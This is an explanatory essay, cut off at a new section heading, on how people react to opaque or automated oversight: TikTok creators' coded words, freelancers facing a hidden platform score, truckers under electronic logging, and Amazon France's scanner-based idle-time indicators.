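One creator in the study by Kojah and colleagues tested for shadowbans by using a custom hashtag and checking where their most popular posts appeared in its search results. If those posts appeared below reposts, the creator took this as confirmation of a shadowban and stopped posting for two to four days, which they said shortened the ban. A random slump would often end within a few days too, with or without a break.

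Creators are sometimes right to suspect suppression. Facebook hides some comments without telling the people who wrote them, and Instagram once apologized to pole dancers for suppressing their hashtags and content. Instagram's chief executive later said that shadowbanning was "not a thing", and the company then admitted that it limited the visibility of some posts. After that, creators had little reason to believe denials, even when they were true.

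In December 2022, Instagram announced that it would show users whether their posts or profiles had become ineligible for recommendation, and let them appeal. Creators have still found the tool opaque and ineffective, according to *Instagram's account status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory* (LSE). Other creators can sometimes provide better information, because their statistics give a creator something to compare with her own. One woman told Kojah and colleagues that she no longer thought Instagram was shadowbanning her, because other artists had shared their statistics and theirs had fallen too.

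### What creators say they do

In *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators who used algospeak. Most believed that the software searched captions, hashtags and on-screen text for keywords, and some thought it also checked the audio. One said that TikTok removed her educational video about sexual assault as bullying because she had written "harassment", but left it up when she disguised the word. Others labeled their videos "fake body" so that the software wouldn't flag a revealing outfit as nudity, and a sex educator whispered words like "vulva".

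Not everyone in the study shared these fears. One creator who spoke openly about abortion rights was surprised that others disguised the topic and wondered whether they really thought TikTok was checking for it.

Steen and colleagues found their participants by searching TikTok for coded words and messaging 198 creators who used them. The interviews therefore help explain why people use algospeak, but they can't show how many TikTok users do, or how often the removals creators fear actually happen.

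Some people use coded words without fear of removal. Calhoun and Fawcett, in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, describe how TikTok creators alter spelling, sound, meaning and gestures, most often when the topic is race, gender or sex. They argue that the practice has spread to posts at little risk of censorship, where people use it to be creative, comment on society or signal their politics. Their study analyzes language, so it doesn't show what share of coded words serve each purpose. *Sexual violence and algospeak, or my case against grape* (2025) reports that surveyed TikTok users mostly disguised words on topics they believed the platform moderated, but that some, particularly Black users, also did it to be creative.

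Kojah and colleagues found that creators changed more than their wording. The study's eight participants included women, pole dancers, and plus-size and LGBTQ creators. Seven of them kept a diary for four weeks, and all eight gave interviews. Some participants withheld posts, and some deleted old ones. One man didn't publish any photographs from his new fetish shoots, although he thought they were excellent, because he didn't know what Instagram counted as "sexual activity". A pole dancer wore leggings on TikTok even though they hindered her movement, and she turned one trick around so that it looked less revealing.

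One woman said her precautions might be superstitious but that she took them anyway. But she refused to disguise the words "lesbian", "autism" or "disability", and thought this was probably why her TikTok account would never recover.

The study shows that people give up lawful posts because they suspect a rule against them, whether or not the rule exists. It included only people who believed a platform had shadowbanned them in the past year, so it can't show how common the experience is or whether platforms treated these creators worse than others.

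### Altered captions in Chinese film recaps

To find out how common coded words are, researchers need to count them in posts that weren't chosen for containing them. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, counted them in such a sample, 200,913 videos from 96 Chinese-language YouTube channels that retell film plots. Of these channels, 73 were also on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they usually had more followers.

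Software read the captions from the picture. A language model then looked for places where creators had replaced Chinese characters with Latin letters, such as "gwy" for *gongwuyuan* (civil servant). Zhao checked the model's suggestions by hand and ended up with a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. The study didn't count emojis, euphemisms or skipped words, so its totals are a minimum.

About 80 percent of the channels altered words, but only 15 percent of the videos contained an altered word. Creators altered words about killing most often, 5.5 percent of the time, followed by words about poison and drugs at 4.3 percent. Zhao's counts for all topics add up to 3.3 million uses of words that somebody had thought worth disguising, and creators altered only about 90,000 of them, or 2.7 percent. A minority of channels did much of the disguising, with about 30 percent altering more than a tenth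 of the dictionary words they used.

Zhao had no record of which captions Douyin restricted, so Zhao restored the original words in a 5 percent sample and ran the text through two commercial tools that creators use to check for risky terms before posting. At least one tool flagged 61 of the 171 restored words, or 36 percent. The tools also raised thousands of other flags, mostly for words that creators hadn't altered. But the toolmakers are guessing at the platforms' rules too, and they have an incentive to exaggerate the danger. The mismatch shows that creators and toolmakers disagree about which words are risky, but not which group is right.

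Douyin's vice president, Liang Li, has said that the restrictions apply only to e-commerce and that many supposed sensitive words are rumors. One example is writing *mi* (rice) for "money." If he is right, creators who avoid the word "money" in a film recap are avoiding a permitted word unnecessarily. Zhao argues that algospeak depends on what users believe about moderation rather than on what platforms moderate. That is plausible, but without Douyin's records nobody can say how much users' beliefs differ from its actual moderation.

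Creators seem to apply one real rule too widely. Chinese law bans absolute claims such as "the best" in advertising, and Douyin warns its merchants about them. Creators sometimes disguised "first" and "most" even when they were only describing a film. They altered such words 3.0 percent of the time in videos that included a sponsor's message, compared with 2.2 percent in other videos from the same channels on the same days, which would fit a fear of the advertising law. However, they altered words about killing less often in the sponsored videos, 3.6 percent of the time compared with 6.5 percent in the others, and Zhao has no explanation for that. Only 498 videos were sponsored, so a few channels could have produced either difference.

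### Whether the disguise works

Emily Tran, who runs an Instagram account about pelvic health, says posts do better with "a little bit of censorship". She told Rewire News Group that her engagement had dropped before she began using coded words (*Sex Educators Are Self-Censoring Online to Avoid Content Bans. Does it Work?*, 2026).

*Fooled by the Algorithm* (Kabát, Prostináková Hossová and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Instagram posts with coded wording, or algospeak, got more engagement. The study covered 450 posts in English, Slovak or Czech, the latest 50 from each of nine sex education accounts. According to Rewire News Group, posts in plain language did not get significantly fewer likes or shares than posts with algospeak. Kabát and colleagues consider algospeak ineffective at evading the algorithm.

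Comparing coded posts with plain ones is too weak a test to show whether coded spelling helps, because creators choose which posts to disguise. Suppose Instagram cuts the likes on plainly worded posts about orgasm from 1,000 to 600, and coded spelling prevents the cut. A creator uses coded spelling in her posts about orgasm but writes plainly about contraception, which Instagram doesn't suppress, and those posts also get 1,000 likes. Her coded and plain posts will then do equally well, even though coded spelling gains her 400 likes on each post about orgasm.

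Likes and shares are also an imperfect measure of reach, since a post can reach fewer people but please more of them. Any plainly worded posts that Instagram removed would be missing from the sample. With only nine accounts, the study could easily miss a modest benefit. In a better test, many creators would write new posts as usual, then choose plain or coded spelling at random for each.

Pinch, Suenzo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 sex education professionals for *It feels incongruent to talk about reducing shame*. Some said that coded wording reinforced the stigma they were trying to reduce. When one of them started saying "seggs" instead of "sex", commenters told her that she couldn't even spell the word or was ashamed to say it. She spent two or three months answering every such comment.

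*Sexual violence and algospeak, or my case against grape* raises particular concerns about "grape" as a code for "rape". Survivors looking for support may not find a post that uses it, and people who have filtered out the subject may see the post anyway. It also says the joke risks trivializing rape, and favors using the accurate word even if platforms suppress it.

### When the reason for caution goes away

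López-Fraile and Alonso Guisande surveyed 502 university students about Instagram and TikTok and reported that the students unanimously perceived censorship and censored themselves in response. Surveys like this measure what people believe, but not how much more they would say if the censorship stopped.

A change at X, formerly Twitter, let researchers test whether fear of other users' disapproval also affects behavior. Until June 2024, anyone could see who had liked a post. X then hid this from everyone except the post's author and the person who had liked it. If embarrassment had been holding people back, they should have begun to like more posts that they wouldn't endorse in public.

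Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, used 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts to test whether risky accounts received more likes once the identities of likers were hidden. The risky accounts belonged to politicians, political influencers, extremists and sex workers on the subscription site OnlyFans, and the comparison accounts belonged to actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers. From eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it, likes for the risky accounts showed no detectable increase relative to likes for the comparison accounts or to the risky accounts' reposts, which had stayed public.

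In a separate survey of 203 users, some people, especially those with more education and income, said they would be modestly more willing to like risky posts if their likes were private. Chuai and colleagues suggest that people's intentions may not match their behavior. Their survey supports this only weakly, because average willingness to like posts didn't change significantly there either. Four weeks may also be too short for users to notice the change and lose old habits, and some may have minded that a post's author could still see who liked it.

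The study was about fear of other users, so it doesn't show that creators would keep using coded words if platforms stopped suppressing plain ones. But it is a reason not to assume they would stop, even if they say they started because of moderation.

### Lost speech or speech in disguise

Avoiding a permitted word for fear of suppression is a chilling effect, even if everyone understands the replacement. But the creator's message may still get through, so algospeak is also displacement. Zhao places it closer to evading censorship than to silence, since the speaker "manages to say something".

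How much the audience loses depends on the word. Regular viewers of film recaps can probably read "gwy" easily, and they still get the whole plot, but "grape" can hide a post from the people who most need it. Creators copy each other's spellings, which is consistent with Penney's theory of conformity but also with the ordinary spread of slang.

Most of the coded words in these studies seem to disguise speech rather than suppress it. The clearer losses are the fetish photographs that one creator never posted and the old posts that others deleted. Zhao's dictionary also contains hardly any political names or LGBTQ terms, perhaps because creators avoid those subjects altogether, although film recaps may rarely need to mention politicians. A count of coded words would leave out posts that people deleted or never made. It could even fall as people became more afraid, if those who had been writing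 "le$bian" stopped posting about lesbians at all.

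## Freelancers rated by a hidden score

Freelancers on some labor platforms can see the score that software gives them, but not how the software calculates it. A low score can lose them work because clients look at scores when deciding whom to hire.

Hatim Rahman, who studies organizations at Northwestern University, researched one such platform for more than three years for *The Invisible Cage* (2021). In a later book, he calls the platform TalentFinder, a pseudonym. He interviewed freelancers and clients, collected documents and observed the platform as a registered user. He joined before the platform hid its scoring formula, so he could see how freelancers reacted to the change.

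### Why nearly everyone had five stars

Under the old system, clients scored each project and higher-paying projects counted for more, according to Gaskell's *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*. A freelancer who got 5 for a $900 project and 3 for a $100 one would have a rating of 4.8 if the scores were weighted by project value. She could estimate how any job would affect her rating.

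But nearly everyone had close to five stars, so clients learned little from the ratings. Rahman wrote on the Marxist Sociology Blog that the system was easy to game.

*Expanding the Locus of Resistance* (Cameron and Rahman, 2022) describes how freelancers tried to secure high ratings on a platform studied under the pseudonym FindWork. Clients scored six aspects of each job, such as quality and meeting deadlines, and the software averaged the scores. Some freelancers asked for a promise of five stars before they would start. One who couldn't finish an Android app refunded eight hours' pay and sent the client his partial code only after getting a perfect rating.

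Others split one project into several contracts, each with its own rating. Suppose a freelancer has three ratings of 5 and one of 3, for an average of 4.5. If a client had split one of the 5-rated projects into four contracts and rated each a 5, the freelancer would have six 5s and one 3, for an average of 4.71.

### What the new score hid

TalentFinder replaced its ratings with a score whose formula it kept secret, and fewer freelancers got top marks. When a project ended, some freelancers' scores rose, some stayed the same, and some fell for no reason they could see. Freelancers had no way to appeal or ask for details. One highly rated freelancer compared the score to getting a grade without knowing the criteria, and asked, "how are you supposed to improve?"

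The most successful and experienced freelancers understood the score no better than anyone else, which surprised Rahman. When freelancers thought they had worked it out, either the formula changed or others reported something different.

Freelancers also had few chances to learn how the score worked. The FindWork projects that Cameron and Rahman examined lasted three months on average. At that pace, a freelancer who took one project at a time would see about four results a year, each from a different job and perhaps a different client. She would struggle to work out the formula even if it never changed. In his dissertation, *Invisible cages* (2019), Rahman called the outcome "superstitious reactivity" because people could never verify whether their actions had affected their success.

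### Experimenting or holding back

Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others limited what they did on the platform. Rahman found that the choice depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform and whether their score had fallen. According to Gaskell, highly rated freelancers who got much of their income from the platform tended to experiment if their score had recently fallen. Those whose scores hadn't recently fallen tended to limit their activity to protect them. Rahman said even people whose scores hadn't changed were "very much on edge."

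This makes sense if a freelancer near the top has little to gain from another good project but a lot to lose from a bad one. The more she depends on the platform, the more she can lose. Suppose a $500 project has a 3 percent chance of damaging her score enough to halve her future income from the platform. If she expects to earn $40,000 there, the expected loss is $600, which is more than the project pays, so she should turn it down. If she expects to earn $2,000, the expected loss is $30. But someone who depends on the platform also needs money now, so she may not be able to turn down risky projects for long.

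In his blog post, Rahman adds that some dependent freelancers whose scores had fallen tried to get clients to work with them off the platform, although this could get them suspended. Gaskell classes this as holding back, not experimenting, so the line between the two responses isn't sharp. Moving a client off the platform is displacement, because the freelancer still does the work elsewhere. TalentFinder gets no revenue from that work, and its records would make it look as if she had given it up.

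Rahman's interviews and observations are good evidence that both responses occurred, and of the reasons people gave for them. They can't show how common each response was across the platform or how much work freelancers gave up. No one randomly assigned freelancers to depend on the platform or to have their scores fall, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern.

### The work they turned down

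TalentFinder's terms gave freelancers "the sole right to determine" which projects to accept, according to an excerpt from Rahman's book (Fast Company Middle East's *Algorithms control workers. Here is one example how*). So they were free to take on a demanding client or an unfamiliar kind of job. If freelancers avoided such work for fear of a lower score, that would be a chilling effect.

In the companion study, one FindWork freelancer put 20 hours into a project, then canceled it without pay because he had decided that the client was inexperienced and might rate him badly. He explained that a client who had paid nothing couldn't leave a rating. Another freelancer built a test version of a website, then canceled the contract because the client was disappointed that he hadn't redesigned the template, though the job description hadn't asked for that.

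Drivers on a ride-hailing service that Cameron studied did much the same. One accepted a shared ride and was minutes from the pickup when the passenger wrote, "I am in a rush." He canceled because he expected the passenger to be in a bad mood and to rate him poorly if he stopped for a yellow light.

In *Pacifying the Algorithm*, Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch (2021) found similar caution in 12,294 comments from an online community of freelancers. Freelancers described contacting fewer clients, undervaluing their own work, keeping their emotions in check and trying to stay "under the radar." The paper calls this anticipatory compliance. People who post in the community may worry more than other freelancers, and their comments don't show how many clients they avoided.

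Freelancers on FindWork knew how it calculated their ratings, yet they still walked away from jobs. Knowing the formula didn't tell them what a client would think, and one designer got 3.65 stars from a client who had ended the contract without a word. So a secret formula can't be the only reason freelancers on TalentFinder were cautious. But secrecy does keep freelancers from calculating the damage and repairing it. The man who gave up 20 hours' pay knew that canceling would protect his rating. Under a hidden score, he would have had to wonder whether canceling would hurt it too.

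A hidden score doesn't necessarily make people do less. Lix and Valentine studied a freelance network that ranked its members by "karma." Freelancers found the ranking opaque and coercive from day to day, but it also made them eager to work on the network's behalf, and their enthusiasm faded when the network dropped the ranking. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes experimental findings on how workers respond to AI evaluation as inconclusive.

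TalentFinder could answer the question better with its own records. If it had introduced the new score for some freelancers before others, it could have compared how many projects each group bid on and accepted. It would also have to look for clients who stopped hiring a freelancer soon after a project, since some of that work may have moved off the platform.

### The invisible cage

Rahman calls the freelancers' situation an "invisible cage." In *Hatim Rahman's "Inside the Invisible Cage"* (2024), a blog post about his book, he explains that he calls it invisible because a platform can change the criteria for success without notice, explanation or recourse. He calls it a cage because algorithms increasingly control people's opportunities without their say.

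The name plays on the "iron cage," sociologist Max Weber's image for control by rational rules. Published criteria can also control people tightly, but people can see what to do. A truck driver whose device records his hours, for example, knows the legal limit. TalentFinder's freelancers felt just as controlled, but they couldn't identify the criteria, so they couldn't adjust to them.

In Calfee and Craswell's model, people who are very unsure what a standard requires may stop trying to meet it, but many of the freelancers Rahman studied kept trying. They may have done so because they could hope to learn from each new score, which the model doesn't allow for, and because they needed the work.

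Freelancers could look for work elsewhere, but Rahman found that no other platform offered the same access to clients. Bellesia (2023), in *Algorithms and their Affordances*, interprets freelancers' experimenting as a sign that workers keep some agency even when the algorithm is opaque. That is true, but a freelancer can try many things without ever learning which ones helped.

### Whether secrecy stops gaming

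TalentFinder hid the formula so that its scores would distinguish between freelancers again. Rahman suggested in *Episode 511* of the unSILOed Podcast that platforms also favor secrecy because it limits their exposure to lawsuits and gaming.

His evidence partly supports the case for secrecy. Freelancers had gamed the old ratings, and even the best of them couldn't work out the new score. But the wider spread of the new scores doesn't show that they were more accurate, since random scores would also have been more spread out. To find out, someone would have to test whether the new score predicted the quality of a freelancer's next project better than the old one did.

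Freelancers could use several of the tricks on FindWork without knowing the formula. A client's promise of five stars should help under any formula that gives weight to client ratings. Splitting contracts helps only under some formulas, and a public formula can remove the advantage by weighting ratings in proportion to a project's value. Four small contracts then count for no more than the one large project they replace. In the earlier example, with four projects of equal value, the freelancer's average would stay at 4.5.

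FindWork also banned freelancers from discussing ratings with clients before a job, but they did so over the platform's own messaging system and saw no sign that it was checking. Enforcing that rule might have reduced gaming without hiding anything from honest freelancers. Secrecy made gaming harder on TalentFinder, but Rahman's evidence doesn't show that the platform needed to hide so much or refuse appeals.

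### Drivers who fear losing their accounts

A low rating or a complaint can get drivers and delivery workers "deactivated," meaning the platform closes their account temporarily or permanently. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) reports a 2023 survey of 127 platform workers in Texas. Sixty-five said they were fearful or very fearful of deactivation, and 40 had experienced it at least once. Nearly half of those 40 said the platform eventually cleared them. The survey wasn't a random sample, so these shares may not hold for other workers.

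In New York, the share of deactivated drivers who regain their accounts varies widely depending on which drivers are counted. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) describes a New York Taxi Workers Alliance survey of nearly 350 deactivated drivers. Almost all had tried to appeal, and more than 90 percent were still locked out. But the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds, said it had won back the accounts of more than 4,000 drivers in the previous year, or 90 percent of the cases it opened.

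Both could be right. Drivers who got their accounts back within a week had little reason to fill in the Alliance's survey. The review panel that the Guild developed with Uber doesn't hear cases involving accusations such as theft or assault, which may be the hardest to win.

Uber said that fewer than 2 percent of its New York drivers permanently lost their accounts in the first half of 2025, mostly over fraud and safety incidents. Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* put that at about 1,500 people, based on roughly 80,000 active drivers in the city. Uber's figure leaves out temporary closures, which can also leave a driver short on rent. If every driver faced the same 2 percent risk every six months, about 11 percent would lose their accounts over three years.

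Drivers may also lose their accounts for reasons unrelated to how they drive. ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* (2026) reports that allegedly fraudulent information or documents accounted for just under 20 percent of deactivations in Chicago in 2024 and more than 41 percent so far in 2026. The city's data don't separate real fraud from mistakes. Uber says in *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026) that a person reviews every appeal, but it doesn't say there how many appeals succeed.

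Workers can also blame a rating for a slump it didn't cause. Simet (2026), in *Testimony Before the Alaska House Committee on Labor and Commerce*, described a Dallas worker whose orders fell off soon after a customer gave him four stars out of five. Simet attributed the drop to the algorithm, but demand might have happened to fall then. On the ride-hailing service Cameron studied, the rating was an average over 500 rides, so one four-star review instead of a five-star one would lower it by only 0.002. The Dallas worker's app may have worked differently, and he had no way to check.

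These surveys measure fear and closures, but not what drivers give up. Cameron and Rahman's interviews offer a few examples. Drivers on the ride-hailing service could decline a ride, but this lowered their acceptance rate. One driver with a 4.93 rating declined a ride despite a warning that it would affect his rating. His rating dropped, and he said he never declined another.

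## Truck drivers and warehouse workers timed by machines

Long-distance truck drivers in the United States know exactly what their rule requires, unlike the freelancers who had to guess how to raise a hidden score. After ten hours off duty, a driver hauling freight may drive for up to 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work. A device connected to the engine records the time. If these drivers responded to automated enforcement by doing anything other than obeying, they can't have done so because the rule was hidden.

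### From paper logs to engine data

Federal rules have limited truckers' hours since 1937. Levinson notes in *'Data Driven' Review* that truckers, their employers and their customers have got around the limits for just as long when it was profitable. Drivers used to write their hours in a paper logbook. A driver who reached her limit 20 minutes short of a truck stop could keep going and write down an earlier time, or drive three more hours and record them as sleep.

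*Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), a rule from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, required most of these drivers to replace the paper logbook with an electronic logging device. It took effect on December 18, 2017, and strict enforcement began the following April. The hours rules did not change, but drivers lost the leeway that paper had given them for both the 20 minutes and the three hours.

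The device records nearly every minute over the limit, and the record is hard to falsify, but it doesn't stop the truck or issue a fine. A driver usually gets into trouble only if an inspector pulls her over and reads the record, so the chance of a penalty still depends on how often inspectors check.

### Fewer hours violations, more unsafe driving

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, examined how truck drivers responded when the law required electronic logging devices. They used data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Many large trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers compared a control group of eight of these companies with small carriers, which had mostly waited until the law forced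 them to switch.

A bad winter or a busy year for freight should affect both groups, so the researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which measures how much more the small carriers changed than the large ones. The comparison works if the two groups would otherwise have changed by similar amounts.

Carriers with a single truck had 43 percent fewer hours violations after the federal mandate for truck monitoring devices, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. They also had 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, which includes speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. Their crashes did not fall relative to those of large carriers, and may have risen. The government had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

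*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, published in MH&L News, gives earlier figures from the same researchers. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional hours violation, such as a false log, in 10.6 percent of inspections of independent owner-operators. The rate fell to 8.0 percent in the first months and 6.0 percent under strict enforcement, then leveled off. Scott and colleagues think some drivers kept breaking the rule because inspections were rare enough that the risk was worth taking.

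In the same article, owner-operators' unsafe driving violations rose from 248 to 356 a week. If they had risen by 6.5 percent, as the large carriers' violations did, they would have reached about 264. These are raw counts, so the 26 percent in the later study is more reliable.

Scott and colleagues call this offense displacement. These truckers apparently swapped one kind of violation for another that the device wasn't designed to detect, whereas drivers who speed up again after a camera repeat the same violation. The change may have reduced safety, because research has linked fatal truck crashes much more closely to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

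### Racing a fixed clock

Most long-distance drivers earn more when they cover more miles. Suppose a driver gets 60 cents a mile and averages 60 mph. When she kept paper logs, she sometimes drove for 12 hours and covered 720 miles. If she stops at the legal limit of 11 hours, she covers only 660 miles and earns $36 less. To cover 720 miles in 11 hours, she would have to average a little over 65 mph.

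Under the 14-hour limit, a driver who starts work at 6 a.m. must stop driving by 8 p.m., even if she spends seven hours waiting at a loading dock. Suppose she leaves the dock at 1 p.m. with 440 miles to go. At 60 mph she would arrive at 8:20, 20 minutes too late. At 65 mph she gets there with 14 minutes to spare. When she kept her own log, she could have driven at 60 and recorded the trip as 20 minutes shorter.

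This explanation is plausible, but the study observed violations and crashes, not drivers' reasons. Small carriers may instead have driven more in 2018. The researchers adjusted for total freight shipments and the number of registered carriers, but neither measures how many miles each small carrier drove, so the adjustments may not fully rule this out.

Inspectors may have changed their behavior too. The Department of Transportation later told Congress that officials spent less time reading logs once they were electronic, which freed them for other enforcement (FreightWaves' *DOT*). That would have mattered most for small carriers, because the large ones had switched to electronic logs long before. If inspectors used the time to write more speeding violations, some of the 26 percent would reflect closer enforcement rather than a change in driving, though that wouldn't explain why crashes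 didn't fall.

In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, Steve Bryan, head of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding and said speeding violations had gone down dramatically across the industry. He compared the eight months before April 1, 2018 with the eight months after. But the mandate had already applied for more than three of the earlier months, and the two periods cover different seasons. Total violations across the industry can also fall while those among the smallest carriers rise.

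In *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, Heller and Sanner, two officials of a carriers' association, objected to treating fewer crashes and less speeding as the mandate's main goal. A device can succeed at recording hours without reducing crashes, but the government had justified the mandate partly by the crashes it would prevent.

Later national figures are inconclusive. The share of driver inspections with at least one hours violation fell from 1.19 percent in December 2017 to about 0.77 percent four years later. This share is far below the owner-operators' 10.6 percent because it covers the whole industry and a narrower set of violations. The share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45 percent in 2018 to 5.07 percent in 2023. By then the hours rules had changed, the pandemic had brought exemptions, and a new drug-testing database had come into use. The department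 said it couldn't separate the effects.

The devices' own records might show whether the clock makes drivers speed. If it does, drivers should speed mostly late in the day and after long waits, and those paid by the hour should speed less than those paid by the mile.

The study did not look for a chilling effect, but the same records could be used to find one. A driver with 40 minutes left may stop early because the next truck stop could be full and she is afraid of going over her limit while looking for a space. With paper logs, she could have kept driving and hidden a small overrun by writing down a false time. Counting the minutes drivers leave unused each day, on routes with plenty of parking and routes with little, would show how common this is.

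Regulators have been reluctant to require another device to stop drivers from speeding in response to electronic logging. In *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026), FMCSA reports that it and another agency withdrew a proposal for speed limiters on heavy vehicles because driving slower than the surrounding traffic can be dangerous. FMCSA is trying two pilot programs that give drivers more control over their schedules. It has also kept the exemption from electronic logging devices for trucks built before 2000, so drivers can still legally avoid the devices by using an old truck.

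### What Amazon's scanners timed

Truckers' devices time a whole day, while handheld scanners in Amazon's French warehouses timed the seconds between two movements. Workers used the scanners to receive, store, pick and pack goods, and each scan added to a record of their speed, errors and pauses. The French data protection authority (CNIL) inspected two of the warehouses in 2019, after press reports about the company's practices, and also received complaints from employees. On December 27, 2023, it ruled that three indicators were illegal, as described in its *Employee monitoring* (2024).

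| Indicator | What triggered it |
|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | Scanning an item for storage less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one |
| "Idle time" | No scan for ten minutes or more |
| "Latency under ten minutes" | No scan for between one and ten minutes |

The first indicator flagged workers for going too fast. Amazon argued that nobody could properly scan and store an item in under 1.25 seconds, so such a short gap probably meant an inventory error or a safety risk. The latency indicator applied around the start and end of shifts and breaks, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*.

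Supervisors saw idle time as a blue bar on a screen. If a worker had too much idle time, or her weekly performance fell by more than 10 percent, Amazon sent her an "awareness letter" and discussed whether she needed retraining. Disciplinary sanctions sometimes followed. Amazon's French warehouses had about 6,200 employees and 21,000 temporary workers in 2019. CNIL found that until April 2020 the company had not properly informed the temporary workers about the data it collected, so the system was less transparent to many people than its exact thresholds suggest.

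CNIL accepted that Amazon needed precise information to run its warehouses. But it objected that workers might have to justify even brief interruptions, and that Amazon kept every worker's detailed data for 31 days. CNIL thought weekly totals would be enough for training and appraisal. It fined Amazon €32 million, partly for separate failings in its video surveillance.

Amazon said that idle time could reveal a technical fault, a worker who needed help or an excessive break, and that supervisors couldn't check in person whether thousands of people were at their stations. SecurityWeek reported that the company nevertheless promised to switch off the 1.25-second signal and raise the idle threshold from ten minutes to 30.

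Amazon then won much of its appeal. On December 23, 2025, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that all three indicators were lawful and cut the fine to €15 million, but agreed with CNIL that keeping all the indicators for 31 days was unlawful. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026) summarizes the Conseil d'État's view that the indicators did not excessively infringe workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe working conditions.

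PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the judges reasoned that the 1.25-second signal didn't require anyone to work at a particular speed, and that the idle indicator didn't count shorter pauses or govern legally required breaks. They accepted the latency indicator because it covered only the moments around scheduled breaks.

### Breaks that a scanner could shorten

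Suppose a warehouse worker has a 30-minute lunch break at noon and the canteen is a four-minute walk from her station. If she walks there and back outside her break, the scanner records a four-minute gap on each side of it, and both gaps count as latency. If she scans until noon and is back at 12:30, nothing is flagged, but she has only 22 minutes to eat. If her contract allows her the walking time and she gives it up to keep her record clean, that is a chilling effect, even though her official break is still 30 minutes.

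The idle indicator instead encourages workers to keep the gaps between scans short. A worker who needs 11 minutes to reach a distant toilet and return may hurry to do it in nine. Or she may scan an item on the way, which resets the clock without getting much done. The blue bar shows that she stopped but not the reason, which a supervisor would have known from watching her.

Neither the regulator nor the court measured whether workers did any of this, for example by counting skipped breaks. CNIL based its judgment that the system put employees under "continuous pressure" on how the system worked and on an investigation that included complaints. The court's view that the system didn't unduly harm working conditions was a legal judgment.

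An inquiry by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, is broader but no more specific about scanners. According to the inquiry, warehouse work has sped up over the years, and the accident rate is high, though somewhat lower in large warehouses, with some accidents going uncounted. Rising orders, staffing and targets could all speed up the work. Undercounting also makes it hard to use official accident figures to compare warehouses that time their workers closely with those that don't.

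Amazon's promised change to the idle threshold would be a better test of whether workers cut their pauses short to avoid an alert. If they did, pauses of eight or nine minutes should have been unusually common under the ten-minute threshold, and pauses of 11 or 12 minutes unusually rare. That pattern should disappear under a 30-minute threshold. Amazon could publish the number of pauses of each length without identifying anyone.

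### How workers take to being tracked

Workers don't necessarily object more to being tracked by software than by a boss. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) found that people were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than tracking that involved human observers. They had expected tracking to feel less unpleasant when no person seemed to be watching, and more acceptable when it felt like feedback rather than control. Amazon's scanners still involved people, however, because supervisors saw the data and workers got letters. Even a worker who prefers the scanner to a supervisor at her shoulder may hurry back from lunch because of it.

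Workers also have reason to distrust software because it may judge a number without its context. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, surveyed 435 European online workers in three waves. They argue that this loss of context is an overlooked influence on whether people comply with surveillance, alter it or resist it, and that earlier research focused too much on loss of control. Repeating the survey helps show which attitudes came first. But the workers described their own reactions, and people who take small jobs online can leave more easily than warehouse employees.

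It would have helped the trucker at the loading dock if the reason for her wait had been taken into account. Her log shows seven hours on duty, and the wait counts toward her 14-hour limit like any other part of her day, even though she couldn't avoid it.

### Better compliance or diverted effort

Employers have good reasons to monitor workers. According to the University of Arkansas summary, many studies have found that monitoring technology reduces absenteeism, shirking and fraud, and some have found improvements in things the technology doesn't measure. FMCSA estimated in 2015 that a logging device would cost $166 to $419 a year, depending on the type, and save $809 in paperwork per driver.

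The devices also protected some truckers. Drivers told the government that the devices had stopped dispatchers from encouraging or forcing them to break the hours limits. Paper logs had left some leeway, which employers could pressure drivers to use. Drivers paid by the mile also said that better records reduced errors in their paychecks.

An employer can't tell from the monitored number whether monitoring has improved the work or only moved effort toward the part being measured. Suppose a warehouse worker takes 30 seconds to store an item and five more to check that it is in the right place. She stores about 103 items an hour. If she skips the check, she stores 120, and her productivity figure rises by 17 percent. The company discovers any misplaced items only when somebody looks for them.

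The trucking study needed crash data because hours violations alone would have made the mandate look like a clear success, when it had clearly succeeded only on the hours rule. Similarly, Amazon's 1.25-second signal was meant to detect haste that would otherwise just raise a worker's scan count. But it also required recording workers' movements in even more detail, which was one of CNIL's objections. An employer could catch the same haste without timing workers by checking a sample of finished shelves for errors, though it would find each mistake later.

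## Job applicants and students who expect an AI to judge them

Job applicants often know only that software will assess them, so they have to guess what it rewards, much as creators guess which words a platform suppresses. Truck drivers, by contrast, know what their logging devices record. Researchers can test the effect of applicants' guesses by leading two groups to expect different judges and keeping everything else the same.

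### Ranking oneself for an algorithm

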